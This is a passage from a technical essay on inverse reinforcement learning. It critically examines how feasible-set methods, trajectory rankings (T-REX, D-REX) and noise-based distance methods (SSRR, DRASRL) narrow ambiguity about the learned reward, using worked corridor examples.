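Tolerance of reward ambiguity can disappear when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove a transfer theorem for rewards that depend on the next state. It covers the state-action pairs whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. For any choice of expected rewards for these pairs in the new environment, some reward function produces all of them and is equivalent to the true reward in the old environment.

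In the corridor, "forward" always moves the walker one step. Suppose the floor becomes slippery and "forward" leaves the walker in place one time in ten. Staying in place after "forward" was impossible before, so the old data are consistent with any reward for it, such as −100. That reward lowers the expected reward of each attempt to go forward by about 10. An agent trained on it leaves at once, with a regret of 1, although it would have reached the goal by persisting.

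Restricting rewards to the state and action rules out this trick, but shaping can still cause regret when the environment changes. Suppose a wall now ends the walk at the seventh "forward", while leaving after five steps leads round to the last step before the goal. With the original reward, an agent takes the detour and gets 1. With the shaped reward, walking into the wall returns 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the detour returns 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1. The agent therefore walks into the wall and its regret is 1, though the same shaped reward caused no regret in the old corridor. A method that removes shaping ambiguity would help someone who plans to use the reward in a new environment, but not someone who trains the policy where the data came from.

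### Keeping the true reward in the set

Narrowing must also keep the true reward in the set. A strong assumption can easily make the set small, but if the assumption is wrong, the set may contain only bad rewards. For example, the learner excluded the true reward by wrongly assuming that the walker who always leaves at the eighth step was optimal.

Even reasonable restrictions can have this effect when the learner has to estimate the environment. Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities move the feasible set only slightly if the rewards are restricted only by their bounds. This guarantee fails once rewards may depend only on the state. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time. If the learner estimates that probability as slightly less than half, it infers the wrong order for the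 two states' rewards, however small the error. Requiring the demonstrated action to be better than the alternatives by a minimum margin can leave no feasible reward.

Data from worse demonstrators can help narrow the feasible set if the learner doesn't treat them as optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study an optimal expert accompanied by suboptimal ones. For each suboptimal expert, the learner knows an upper bound ξ on how much less return that expert gets than the optimal one from any state. This limits how bad the suboptimal expert's different choices can be. Suppose one walker always reaches the goal and another always leaves at the eighth step, losing at most ξ = 1 in return. The second walker adds the constraint A_7 ≤ 1, which removes every reward that gives −100 for this exit and 1 at the goal.

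The set shrinks only if the second expert behaves differently from the first and the bound is tight enough. It also takes more data to estimate, especially when the suboptimal experts choose among their actions at random. The constraint only limits how large losses can be, so it doesn't remove the rewards that cause regret in an unchanged corridor, which have a loss of zero. The zero reward satisfies the constraint for any ξ. The result of Poiani and colleagues does reduce ambiguity, since the rewards it removes are inconsistent with the data, but in this example it doesn't improve a policy trained in the same corridor.

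### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the optimal expert and uses only imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared suboptimality level ε, an upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

They describe demonstrator k by an occupancy measure d_k, the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends on each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1. The demonstrator's normalised return is r·d_k, the sum over all pairs of reward times share. Rewards are non-negative and also add up to 1 over all pairs, which fixes their scale. A reward is feasible if there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

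v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′), for every state and action

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first line makes v at least as high as the best return available from each state. The second requires each demonstrator's return to be within ε_k of v's estimate of the best return. Both lines are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can search the set.

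Declaring a level of 1 for the habitual walker, in the corridor's original units, means assuming that the walker loses at most 1 relative to the best policy. This makes the true reward feasible again, but it also allows a reward that gives 1 for leaving at the first step and 0 for everything else. The walker gets 0 under that reward, which is within 1 of the best, and an agent trained on it leaves at once. When the demonstrator may be suboptimal, harmful behavior can therefore score strictly higher than the demonstrated behavior under a feasible reward, rather than only tie with it.

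More demonstrators can remove such rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator with level ε′ strictly shrinks the set if

ε′ < α / |Z|

where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, |Z| is their number, and α is the share of time the newcomer spends outside Z. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the level must be below 0.004. The threshold is low partly because the rewards add up to 1 over all pairs.

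The proof constructs a reward that is spread evenly over the pairs in Z and is zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, so it was feasible before the new demonstrator was added. The new demonstrator loses α / |Z| by visiting pairs outside Z. This is more than its declared level ε′ permits, so adding it rules out this reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The feasible set shrinks exactly when ε′ is below the new demonstrator's largest shortfall over all rewards that were feasible before.

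The theorem also assumes that the declared levels do not exclude any reward the learner hopes to recover. A stricter level removes more rewards, but one that is too strict can remove the true reward.

### How close the set gets to the right one

Kim and colleagues also bound the mismatch between their feasible set and the one an optimal demonstrator would have produced. They measure it by the most that the truly optimal policy falls short of optimal under any reward in their set. If this is zero, the policy is optimal under every reward in the set.

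One bound applies when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators resembles the optimal policy. The mismatch is at most the distance between the mixture's occupancy measure and the optimal policy's, summed over all state-action pairs, plus the mixture's average declared level. For example, a distance of 0.05 and an average level of 0.02 give a bound of 0.07.

The other bound needs no demonstrator close to optimal. Take any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The bound requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′, under which the optimal policy d* is optimal, with two properties. Demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ must be within δ of its declared limit, and going from r′ to r̃ must raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall under r̃ is then

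(shortfall of d* under r̃) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + (shortfall of d_k under r′)

The first term exceeds δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ε_k − δ. The sum therefore exceeds ε_k, so the demonstrator rules out r̃. If this works for every such r̃, the mismatch is at most δ. Many people who are each good at a different part of a task could in principle satisfy the condition. But the levels must be close to the truth, so a safe overestimate would not be enough.

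Neither bound guarantees a good policy. A reward that is the same for every state-action pair makes all policies optimal, so no demonstrator falls short under it and no declared level can exclude it. It also adds nothing to the mismatch, because the truly optimal policy is optimal under it too. The mismatch can therefore be zero even when the set contains a reward that doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

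Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and offer several remedies. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some margin adds a linear constraint that the constant reward violates. They also penalise state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited, which assumes something about the unseen parts of the task. If the best policy relies on actions that nobody demonstrated, a large enough penalty excludes the true reward. Finally, they choose the remaining reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy.

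### A grid with detours and a language model with tools

The first experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that teleport the agent elsewhere. Demonstrators follow the optimal route except at portals they don't know about. Kim and colleagues took 100 trajectories from each demonstrator, declared a level of 0.1 for all of them, and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They compared their method with a maximum-entropy baseline, which fits one reward to all the demonstrators' behaviour by maximum likelihood. The scores are the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

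| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The demonstrators who each know only one portal are the more interesting case because none of them is near optimal, even at the end. At any given portal, nineteen of the twenty act wrongly, so a method that fits the most common behaviour learns the mistake. The feasible-set method allows each demonstrator a limited amount of error and searches for a reward compatible with all of them.

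The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of narrowing. Adding a demonstrator changes both the constraints and the choice of reward, because the method picks the reward that favours the average demonstrator over a baseline. Like the bounds, the score doesn't rule out a constant reward, which would get a perfect 0. The rule for picking a reward works against constant rewards, but a low score alone doesn't show that an agent trained on the reward would find the goal efficiently.

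In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. Over ten runs, the feasible-set method averaged 70.2%, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3%.

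This test is more informative about degenerate rewards, because a constant reward would score 50%. The baseline scored below 50%, so it had learned to prefer the errors. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned scores, because they thought another optimisation stage would make the comparison less clear. The experiment therefore shows better judgement between pairs of answers, but it does not show how well a model trained on those judgements would answer.

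In practice, the levels may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild levels and gradually lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Lowering a level never adds rewards to the set, but it can remove the true reward as well as wrong ones. For the walker who always leaves at the eighth step, any level below 1 removes the true reward.

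## What rankings of trajectories rule out

The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues requires someone to specify how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. A ranking requires less information, since a person only has to judge which of two trajectories is better. An algorithm can also generate the ranking, as DRASRL and its predecessor D-REX do.

### The ranking loss and T-REX

Suppose a labeller prefers trajectory B to trajectory A. Let R̂(A) and R̂(B) be the returns that a network predicts by adding up its rewards along each trajectory. The Bradley-Terry model, also called the Luce-Shepard rule, gives this choice the probability

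P(B over A) = exp R̂(B) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B))

The ranking loss for the pair is −log P(B over A), and training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between the two predicted returns, B's minus A's. A gap of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a gap of 1 gives 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. A gap of −1, which puts the pair in the wrong order, gives 1.31.

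The all-zero reward fits any set of demonstrations, but it can't fit a strict preference because it predicts a tie. Other constant rewards also fail if the trajectories are equally long, but they may fit well if the lengths differ. For example, a reward of 1 for every step in the corridor gives the full walk 10 and leaving at once 1, so it fits a preference for the full walk.

T-REX applies this loss to demonstrations that someone has already ranked. In the robot experiments, Brown, Goo and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true returns. They drew 5,000 random pairs of trajectories, cut a 50-step snippet from each trajectory, and labelled the snippets by the trajectories' ranks. They trained five networks this way and used the average of the rescaled outputs as the agent's reward, along with the simulator's usual penalty on effort. They report that the resulting policies often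 scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

Snippets provide more training examples, but their labels are less reliable. For example, the sixth to eighth steps of a full walk in the corridor and the first three steps of a walk that ends early both have a true return of 0, yet the label ranks the first snippet higher. A network trained on many such pairs learns to score later positions higher. This is harmless in the corridor, but it reflects an assumption about progress that doesn't follow from the ranking.

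### D-REX, step by step

D-REX, by Brown, Goo and Niekum, removes the need for a person to rank anything.

1. Clone the demonstrator. The clone learns from one trajectory of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot, or ten trajectories for each Atari game.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, a random action replaces the clone's choice with probability ε. The robots get 20 levels from 0 to 0.95 with five trajectories at each, and the games get five levels from 0.02 to 1 with 20 trajectories at each.
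3. Rank the trajectories by noise level, with less noise counted as better.
4. Fit a reward to snippets of these trajectories with the T-REX loss.
5. Freeze the reward and train a policy on it, for 1 million steps on the robots or 50 million frames on the games.

D-REX assumes that more noise makes the policy worse. In the corridor, a clone of the perfect walker at noise level ε goes forward with probability 1 − ε/2, because half of the random actions are also "forward". It reaches the goal in 90% of attempts at noise level 0.02, 26% at 0.25, 5.6% at 0.5 and 0.9% at 0.75. D-REX therefore ranks the policies correctly, but it misranks many pairs of trajectories. When one trajectory comes from level 0.5 and the other from 0.75, both fail in about 94% of pairs. Their true returns are then equal, yet D-REX labels the one from level 0.5 as better.

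The walker who always leaves at the eighth step violates the assumption altogether. Its clone never reaches the goal without noise, whereas a random policy reaches it about once in 1,024 attempts. Any trajectory that reaches the goal therefore comes from a noisy run, and D-REX ranks it below the noiseless runs, which all miss. Brown, Goo and Niekum require demonstrations to be better than random behaviour, which excludes this walker. But a demonstrator that looks competent can fail this requirement when reward comes only at the end of a task.

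Their theoretical support for the assumption is limited. If the clone picks the best action in a share β of states and there are many actions to choose from, the expected share of wrong actions is 1 − β(1 − ε), which rises steadily with the noise level ε. But the number of wrong actions doesn't determine the return, since one mistake can lower the return more than ten others. The experimental support is stronger. In tests on two robots and seven games, average returns fell almost steadily as noise increased.

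### How well D-REX worked

The D-REX policy outscored the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It scored 2,072 against 1,168 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah. It also beat cloning and GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, on every task except Hopper and Pong. For the games, Brown, Goo and Niekum added a control, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it survives.

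| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The constant reward uses no demonstrations or rankings, but it also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. High scores on these games are therefore weak evidence that the ranking identified the true reward. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. The D-REX scores are also the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, which requires access to the true reward.

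With the noise ranking alone, the fitted reward often gave the agent a little for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. Brown, Goo and Niekum removed this harmful reward by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them last by hand.

### Each comparison is a half-space

It is easy to see what a comparison rules out if the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The return of a trajectory is then w·Φ, where Φ adds up the features along the way. Preferring B to A means

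w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

The weights that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

Suppose three trajectories, A, B and C, have feature totals of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the true ranking from best to worst is A, B, C. B ranks above C and their totals differ by (1, 0), so the first weight must be positive. A ranks above B and their totals differ by (0, 1), so the second weight must be positive too. Each comparison leaves half of the possible directions for w, and together they leave a quarter. Ranking A above C rules out no further directions, because two positive weights already guarantee it.

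The remaining quarter still contains very different rewards. Weights of (1, 0.01) make the first feature matter a hundred times as much as the second, and weights of (0.01, 1) do the reverse. Only a comparison that involves a trade-off between the features can separate them. For example, preferring feature totals of (1, 0) to (0, 1) shows that the first weight is larger. With enough different trade-offs, a ranking can determine the ratio of the weights to any precision. DRASRL's first premise is that rankings leave out how much better one trajectory is than another. This is therefore true of many rankings, but not all.

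In the corridor, ranking the full walk above each of the ten exits gives the same ten inequalities that make the full walk optimal, but rules out ties. A perfect optimiser can incur regret there only if a feasible reward has ties, so this ranking removes all of that regret. However, the ranking requires a recording of the full walk. If every recorded walker leaves at the eighth step or earlier, ranking the recordings does not constrain the last three "forward" actions.

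### The case for rankings over an optimal demonstration

Brown, Goo and Niekum give two propositions to show why rankings help. In Proposition 1, an agent chooses among three states. The expert picks the best one, and one of the remaining two is much better than the other. A reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for both alternatives explains the expert's choice perfectly but treats the alternatives as equal. A ranking of all three states rules out that reward.

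This improves the reward without improving the policy in the same environment, since the agent picks the best state either way. It helps if the environment changes so that the best state is out of reach, because an agent with the superficial reward would then have no reason to prefer the better alternative.

For rewards that are linear in features, with the length of w limited to 1, a total ranking of a class of policies leaves no more volume than knowing which policy is optimal (Proposition 2). This is because a total ranking already includes the comparisons of the optimal policy with every other policy, and the comparisons among the rest can only reduce the volume further.

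The two-feature example shows how much depends on including the optimal policy. Treat A, B and C as the only three policies available.

| What the learner knows | Share of directions left |
|---|---|
| A is optimal | 3/8 |
| The full order A, B, C | 1/4 |
| B is better than C | 1/2 |

Without A, the ranking leaves more ambiguity than an optimal demonstration would. It also allows rewards that penalise the second feature, under which A is worse than B. D-REX's rankings lack an optimal trajectory too, because its best trajectories come from a clone of a suboptimal demonstrator. Proposition 2 therefore doesn't show that D-REX's rankings leave less ambiguity than an optimal demonstration does.

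### How many comparisons it takes

Corollary 1 puts a number on the reduction. According to Brown, Goo and Niekum, removing x% of the ambiguity takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random half-spaces. For 99% this is about 6.6, so seven comparisons would be enough.

The formula assumes that every comparison removes half of the remaining false rewards, because its proof treats every false reward as contradicted by about half of all true comparisons. But a reward close to the true one ranks almost all pairs of trajectories the same way. With two weights, a direction one degree from the true one has only a 1 in 180 chance of being ruled out by a random comparison. On average, k random comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the circle of possible directions, so seven comparisons leave an eighth of it, and a 99% reduction takes 99 comparisons.

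(The halving is closer to correct when there are many more weights than comparisons, because most directions are then nearly at right angles to the true one. It still slows down as the surviving rewards get closer to the truth.)

Random half-spaces are also unavailable in practice, as Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge. They use noise to vary the comparisons instead, but the comparisons may still be similar. Suppose the clone's trajectories have average feature totals of (10, 5), random behaviour averages (0, 0), and the totals shrink in proportion as noise increases. Twenty noise levels give 190 pairs, but every average difference is a multiple of (2, 1), so all 190 comparisons define the same half-space and leave half of the circle. Individual trajectories vary around these averages, so their differences can point in other directions, but chance then has more influence on which trajectory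 is really better.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also describe noise as an efficient heuristic for generating demonstrations under different transition dynamics, which would connect D-REX to Amin and Singh's result about watching an agent in many environments. The analogy is loose because Amin and Singh's agent works out the best behaviour for each new environment, and its adjustments reveal information about its reward function. The cloned policy in D-REX does not adjust to the noise.

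### Order and magnitude

A learned reward function can rank two trajectories correctly and still get the difference between their returns wrong. Whether that difference can be inferred from comparisons depends on how the labeller makes them. Skalse and colleagues work out what remains ambiguous about the reward after unlimited comparisons in one environment, ignoring rewards for transitions that can never occur.

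| Type of comparison | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-noisy choices between parts of trajectories | Nothing |
| Boltzmann-noisy choices between full trajectories | Potential shaping, with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over full trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Error-free order of full trajectories | At least the same shaping and scaling |
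| Error-free order of parts of trajectories | At least scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in the same order |

A Boltzmann-noisy labeller makes more mistakes when two returns are close. The probability of choosing trajectory B over A follows the Bradley-Terry formula with each return multiplied by a reliability β. If β is 1 and the labeller picks B 73% of the time, B's return is about 1 higher than A's; at 95%, it is about 3 higher. An error-free labeller would pick B every time in both cases, so the information about the size of the gap comes from the mistakes. Estimating the gap this way requires errors of exactly this form and many judgements of each pair.

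Comparing parts of trajectories can also reveal shaping. For example, a labeller might choose between the first "forward" in the corridor and an empty trajectory. Under the original reward both are worth 0, so the labeller picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward the step is worth 0.1, and with β = ln 9 the labeller picks it 55% of the time. T-REX and D-REX also train on snippets, but the snippets inherit the labels of whole trajectories instead of being judged themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply.

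Reward magnitudes affect which policy is best when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose leaving the corridor after three steps gives a reward of 0.5, and an agent that continues from there reaches the goal only 60% of the time. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.6, so the best policy continues. If leaving gave 0.7, the best policy would leave. The trajectories have the same order in both cases, with the goal first, this exit second and everything else last. In the ordinary corridor, every action has a certain outcome, so the agent can follow the top-ranked trajectory.

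### Where D-REX's magnitudes come from

D-REX's labels come from noise levels, not from a labeller whose mistakes would indicate how close two trajectories are. If the network can satisfy every label, the loss has no minimum, because doubling all the rewards lowers it again. The size of the rewards then depends on weight decay, which penalises large network weights, and on when training stops. Brown, Goo and Niekum use weight decay for the robots, and for the games they stop training when the error on held-out pairs has failed to improve six times in a row.

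These choices also affect the weights' relative sizes. Suppose the data contain nine copies of the comparison (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1), and gradient descent starts from zero weights. The first weight initially grows nine times as fast as the second. As training continues, both weights grow more slowly, and the ratio between them falls from 9 towards 1. The learned trade-off between the features therefore depends on how often each comparison appears and when training stops, neither of which is related to the true reward.

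Labels can also conflict, because different noise levels sometimes produce the same behaviour. The loss then does have frequencies to fit, but they reflect how the noise works. Suppose D-REX had unlimited full trajectories from just two noise levels, 0.02 and 0.25, and a reward that could depend on the action. The loss would be lowest if the reward for each action were

log(probability at the lower noise level / probability at the higher level)

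The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same at both levels. In the corridor, the clone's chosen action gets log(0.99/0.875) = 0.12 and the other action gets log(0.01/0.125) = −2.53. This rewards acting like the clone, which leads to the goal if the clone always goes forward. If the clone leaves at the eighth step, the reward favours leaving there, and a policy trained on it copies the mistake.

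The actual D-REX reward depends on the agent's observations, not its actions, so the network must rely on state features that become rarer as noise increases. Such features may keep improving beyond anything in the demonstrations, as distance travelled does for a running robot. D-REX probably needs this kind of generalisation to outperform its demonstrators, because optimising a reward that fits the same labels perfectly can just reproduce the clone.

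### A ranking loss that picks the wrong action

Kim and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.9 that a ranking-based estimator can keep a large error even when the data include an optimal demonstrator. Their example has one decision and three actions, of which the first is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two middling ones almost always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The estimator receives three comparisons, which correctly rank each of the other demonstrators above the bad one.

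The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, so increasing one means reducing another. Rewarding the second action improves the fit to two comparisons, while rewarding the first mainly improves the fit to one. The likelihood is highest when the second action gets all the reward, which ties the best and worst demonstrators but fits the other two comparisons better. An agent trained on this reward always takes the second action, and the truly optimal policy gets a return of 0, the largest possible error.

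The example leaves out the obvious comparison between the best demonstrator and a middling one. Adding it once gives the first action almost nine-tenths of the reward, which restores the right policy. The proposition therefore shows that correct but badly chosen comparisons can make the loss produce the wrong policy, not that ranking methods usually fail. D-REX compares many noise levels, so it is less likely to have this gap. But for the robots it discards pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, which removes the comparisons between the best trajectories and the next best.

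Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of their grid experiment. They say it performed worse than both methods they tested and needs strict orderings that their setting doesn't provide, but give no scores for it.

### Ranking against the current policy

Sikchi and co-authors' *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* trains the reward and the policy together. As Microsoft Research (2023) describes it, one player fits a reward to a set of rankings and the other trains a policy to maximise that reward. The policy's latest behaviour then enters the rankings below the expert's. If the policy exploits an error in the reward, the next round of rankings can correct that error. T-REX and D-REX can't make this correction once they have frozen the reward.

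The game also constrains the size of the rewards. Its loss pulls the reward towards 0 in states the less preferred behaviour visits and towards a chosen number k in states the preferred behaviour visits. If the preferred behaviour visits a state three times as often as the other, the loss for that state is lowest at a reward of 3k/4. The rewards therefore can't grow without limit, but the designer chooses their scale, and visit frequencies determine the values between 0 and k. Stable magnitudes can make policy training easier even if the learned reward is no closer to the true one.

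In simulation, the method learned to open a door and to manipulate a pen with a robot hand from observations of an expert and a handful of expert-annotated preferences. Expert observations alone were not enough. These results are good evidence that preferences can improve a policy, but not that they identified the reward. Microsoft Research reports that the method did not learn robust rewards that others could reuse, and that it cannot handle noisy preferences.

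### Uncertain rankings

T-REX and D-REX treat every label as equally trustworthy, although some trajectories are much harder to rank than others. Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, try to learn where the ranking is unclear. Their network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward of each state-action pair. The variance is supposed to be large where good and bad demonstrators behave alike.

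However, the loss can't separate the reward's mean μ from its variance σ². Averaging the exponential of a normally distributed reward gives exp(μ + σ²/2), and the loss depends only on this value. A reward with mean 1 and no variance therefore fits the rankings exactly as well as one with mean 0 and variance 2. The method adds this ambiguity, which matters because Lin and Shin train the policy on the mean alone.

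In Lin and Shin's tests on three simulated robots, the new method ranked trajectories slightly more accurately than T-REX, with 99.88% against 99.78% on Hopper, 98.42% against 97.35% on Ant and 98.67% against 98.42% on HalfCheetah. They report that its policies also earned higher true returns, but they didn't compare it with SSRR, a later method that also learns from noise-ranked trajectories. The new method and T-REX both performed poorly on HalfCheetah even though both ordered more than 98% of pairs correctly, so a nearly perfect ranking score doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

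## What information about distances adds to rankings

A reward can order nearly every pair of trajectories correctly and still train a poor policy, as Lin and Shin found on HalfCheetah. One possible reason is that a ranking shows which of two trajectories is better but not by how much. DRASRL's second argument is that the distance between the trajectories supplies this missing information and so rules out rewards that the ranking allows.

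### What a known gap rules out

Information about distances can narrow the possible weights much further than a ranking does, as the earlier example with two weights shows. Trajectories A, B and C have feature totals of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and ranking them in that order leaves every pair of positive weights possible, a quarter of all directions. B's return exceeds C's by the first weight, and A's exceeds B's by the second. If the first difference is known to be twice the second, the first weight must be twice the second weight. Only one direction satisfies this, about 27 degrees from the first weight's axis.

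If the true weights are equal, however, the true direction is at 45 degrees and the learner has excluded it. This error can't be detected from the ranking, because both directions order the trajectories correctly. Suppose an agent trained on the wrong weights must choose between feature totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). It values them at 2 and 1.5 and takes (1, 0), although (0, 1.5) is worth 50% more under the true weights.

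A comparison can be correct even if the returns are somewhat misjudged, as long as their order is right, but a ratio that is even slightly wrong excludes the true reward. In this example, any exact ratio, right or wrong, removes all the remaining ambiguity as measured by volume. The distance between the surviving reward and the true one is therefore a more useful measure.

Correct differences in reward can also determine which action is best when outcomes are uncertain, where a ranking may not be enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a risky action with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, which is worth taking only if the prize is large enough.

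Complete information about the gaps between returns would be enough to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-noisy labeller determine every return up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping would still be undetermined, so distances can't remove the ambiguity that causes problems when the environment changes.

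The learner needs a source for the gaps. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, an expert scores the trajectories. Other methods use the time between two frames of a video. The two methods below have only unscored demonstrations, so they work out the gaps from the noise they add to a policy.

### SSRR and the noise-performance curve

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) introduce a method called SSRR in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. They object that D-REX's loss ignores how far apart the noise levels are. They take three trajectories with increasing noise and hold the returns of the best and worst fixed. The loss is then lowest when the middle return is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore produce the same fitted returns as 0%, 1% and 100%.

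(Even spacing is special to three levels. With four, the same loss makes the middle gap larger than the outer two. The objection still holds, because the loss depends only on the order of the levels.)

To find out how noise really affects performance, Chen and colleagues trained strong agents on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, then replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones. The returns followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

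σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the curve, y₀ moves it up or down, x₀ moves it sideways and k sets its steepness. The average R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

The Atari part of this evidence is weak because it covers only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters will closely fit most sets of five points. The robot tasks, with 20 levels, are a better test. However, all the agents were well trained, while SSRR applies the curve to policies learned from poor demonstrations.

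Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, divide SSRR into four optimisation steps.

1. Learn an initial reward and policy by adversarial IRL. A reward network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, while the policy learns to earn that reward. Chen and colleagues add noise to the policy during this training, because the reward would otherwise be reliable only near the policy's current behaviour. They then run the policy at increasing noise levels and add up the initial reward along each trajectory.
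2. Fit the sigmoid to these totals, which smooths out some of the initial reward's errors.
3. Fit a new reward network so that each trajectory's return matches the curve at its noise level. The loss is the average of (R̂(τ) − σ(η))², where R̂(τ) is the predicted return of trajectory τ.
4. Train a policy on the new reward.

In step 3, the network trains on snippets of 50 to 500 steps from trajectories of 1,000. Each snippet's target is the curve's value multiplied by the snippet's share of the trajectory's length, which assumes that reward accumulates evenly. For a noiseless full walk in the corridor, this would push the reward for each "forward" towards 0.1, as in the shaped reward. The even spread is harmless in the corridor, but it is an assumption of the method rather than information from the demonstrator.

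The gaps also depend on the initial reward, which SSRR infers from the same demonstrations and which therefore inherits their ambiguity. If the walker always leaves at the eighth step, the initial reward will probably favour leaving there. The fitted curve will then fall as noise increases, even though noise slightly raises this walker's true return. SSRR does learn how quickly noise moves a policy away from the demonstrated behaviour in the environment. But the sigmoid may not be essential, since Cui and colleagues got comparable results with other curves, including some they picked by hand.

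*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) still uses this approach, fitting a separate noise-performance curve for each demonstrator's strategy. It splits each reward into a part shared by all demonstrators and a part specific to the strategy. The curves constrain only the sum of the two parts, so the split depends on a penalty that keeps the specific parts small and on another loss that makes the strategies easier to tell apart.

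### DRASRL's premise

DRASRL does without an initial reward or a fitted curve. Li and colleagues instead assume that the difference between two trajectories' returns is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them:

|R_i − R_j| ∝ Dist(π_i, π_j)

They measure this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two policies give each action. It is 0 if the policies act identically in a state and 1 if they never choose the same action there.

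They support the assumption with a theorem about expected discounted returns J:

|J(π_i) − J(π_j)| ≤ α × (the largest distance between the policies in any state), where α = 2r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof bounds how much a different choice at one step can change the reward and everything that follows. It then allows for such a difference at every step, which is why 1 − γ is squared.

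The theorem gives only an upper bound on the difference between two policies' returns. Policies close together must have similar returns, but policies far apart may too. In the corridor, a policy that leaves at the first step and one that leaves at the second are at the maximum distance of 1 in the starting state, yet both earn 0. A robot that always pushes with a force of 0.50 and one that always pushes with 0.51 are also at distance 1, because they never take exactly the same action, but their returns would probably be almost equal.

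The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 20,000. Two returns can then differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.01. Neighbouring noise levels in Li and colleagues' robot experiments are 0.05 apart, which gives a bound of 1,000. The theorem also cannot narrow the feasible reward set, because it holds for every reward function within the size limit, including the zero reward.

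### Equal distances, unequal losses

All the policies that DRASRL compares are noisy versions of one clone, which makes the distance easy to calculate. Suppose there are |A| actions and the clone always chooses the same one in a given state. At noise level ε, the probability of that action is 1 − ε + ε/|A|, and each other action has probability ε/|A|. The distance between two noise levels is therefore

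|ε_i − ε_j| × (1 − 1/|A|)

For continuous actions, such as a robot's, the distance between two noise levels is |ε_i − ε_j|. Neither formula depends on the environment, so the distance is the same whether mistakes in the task are trivial or fatal.

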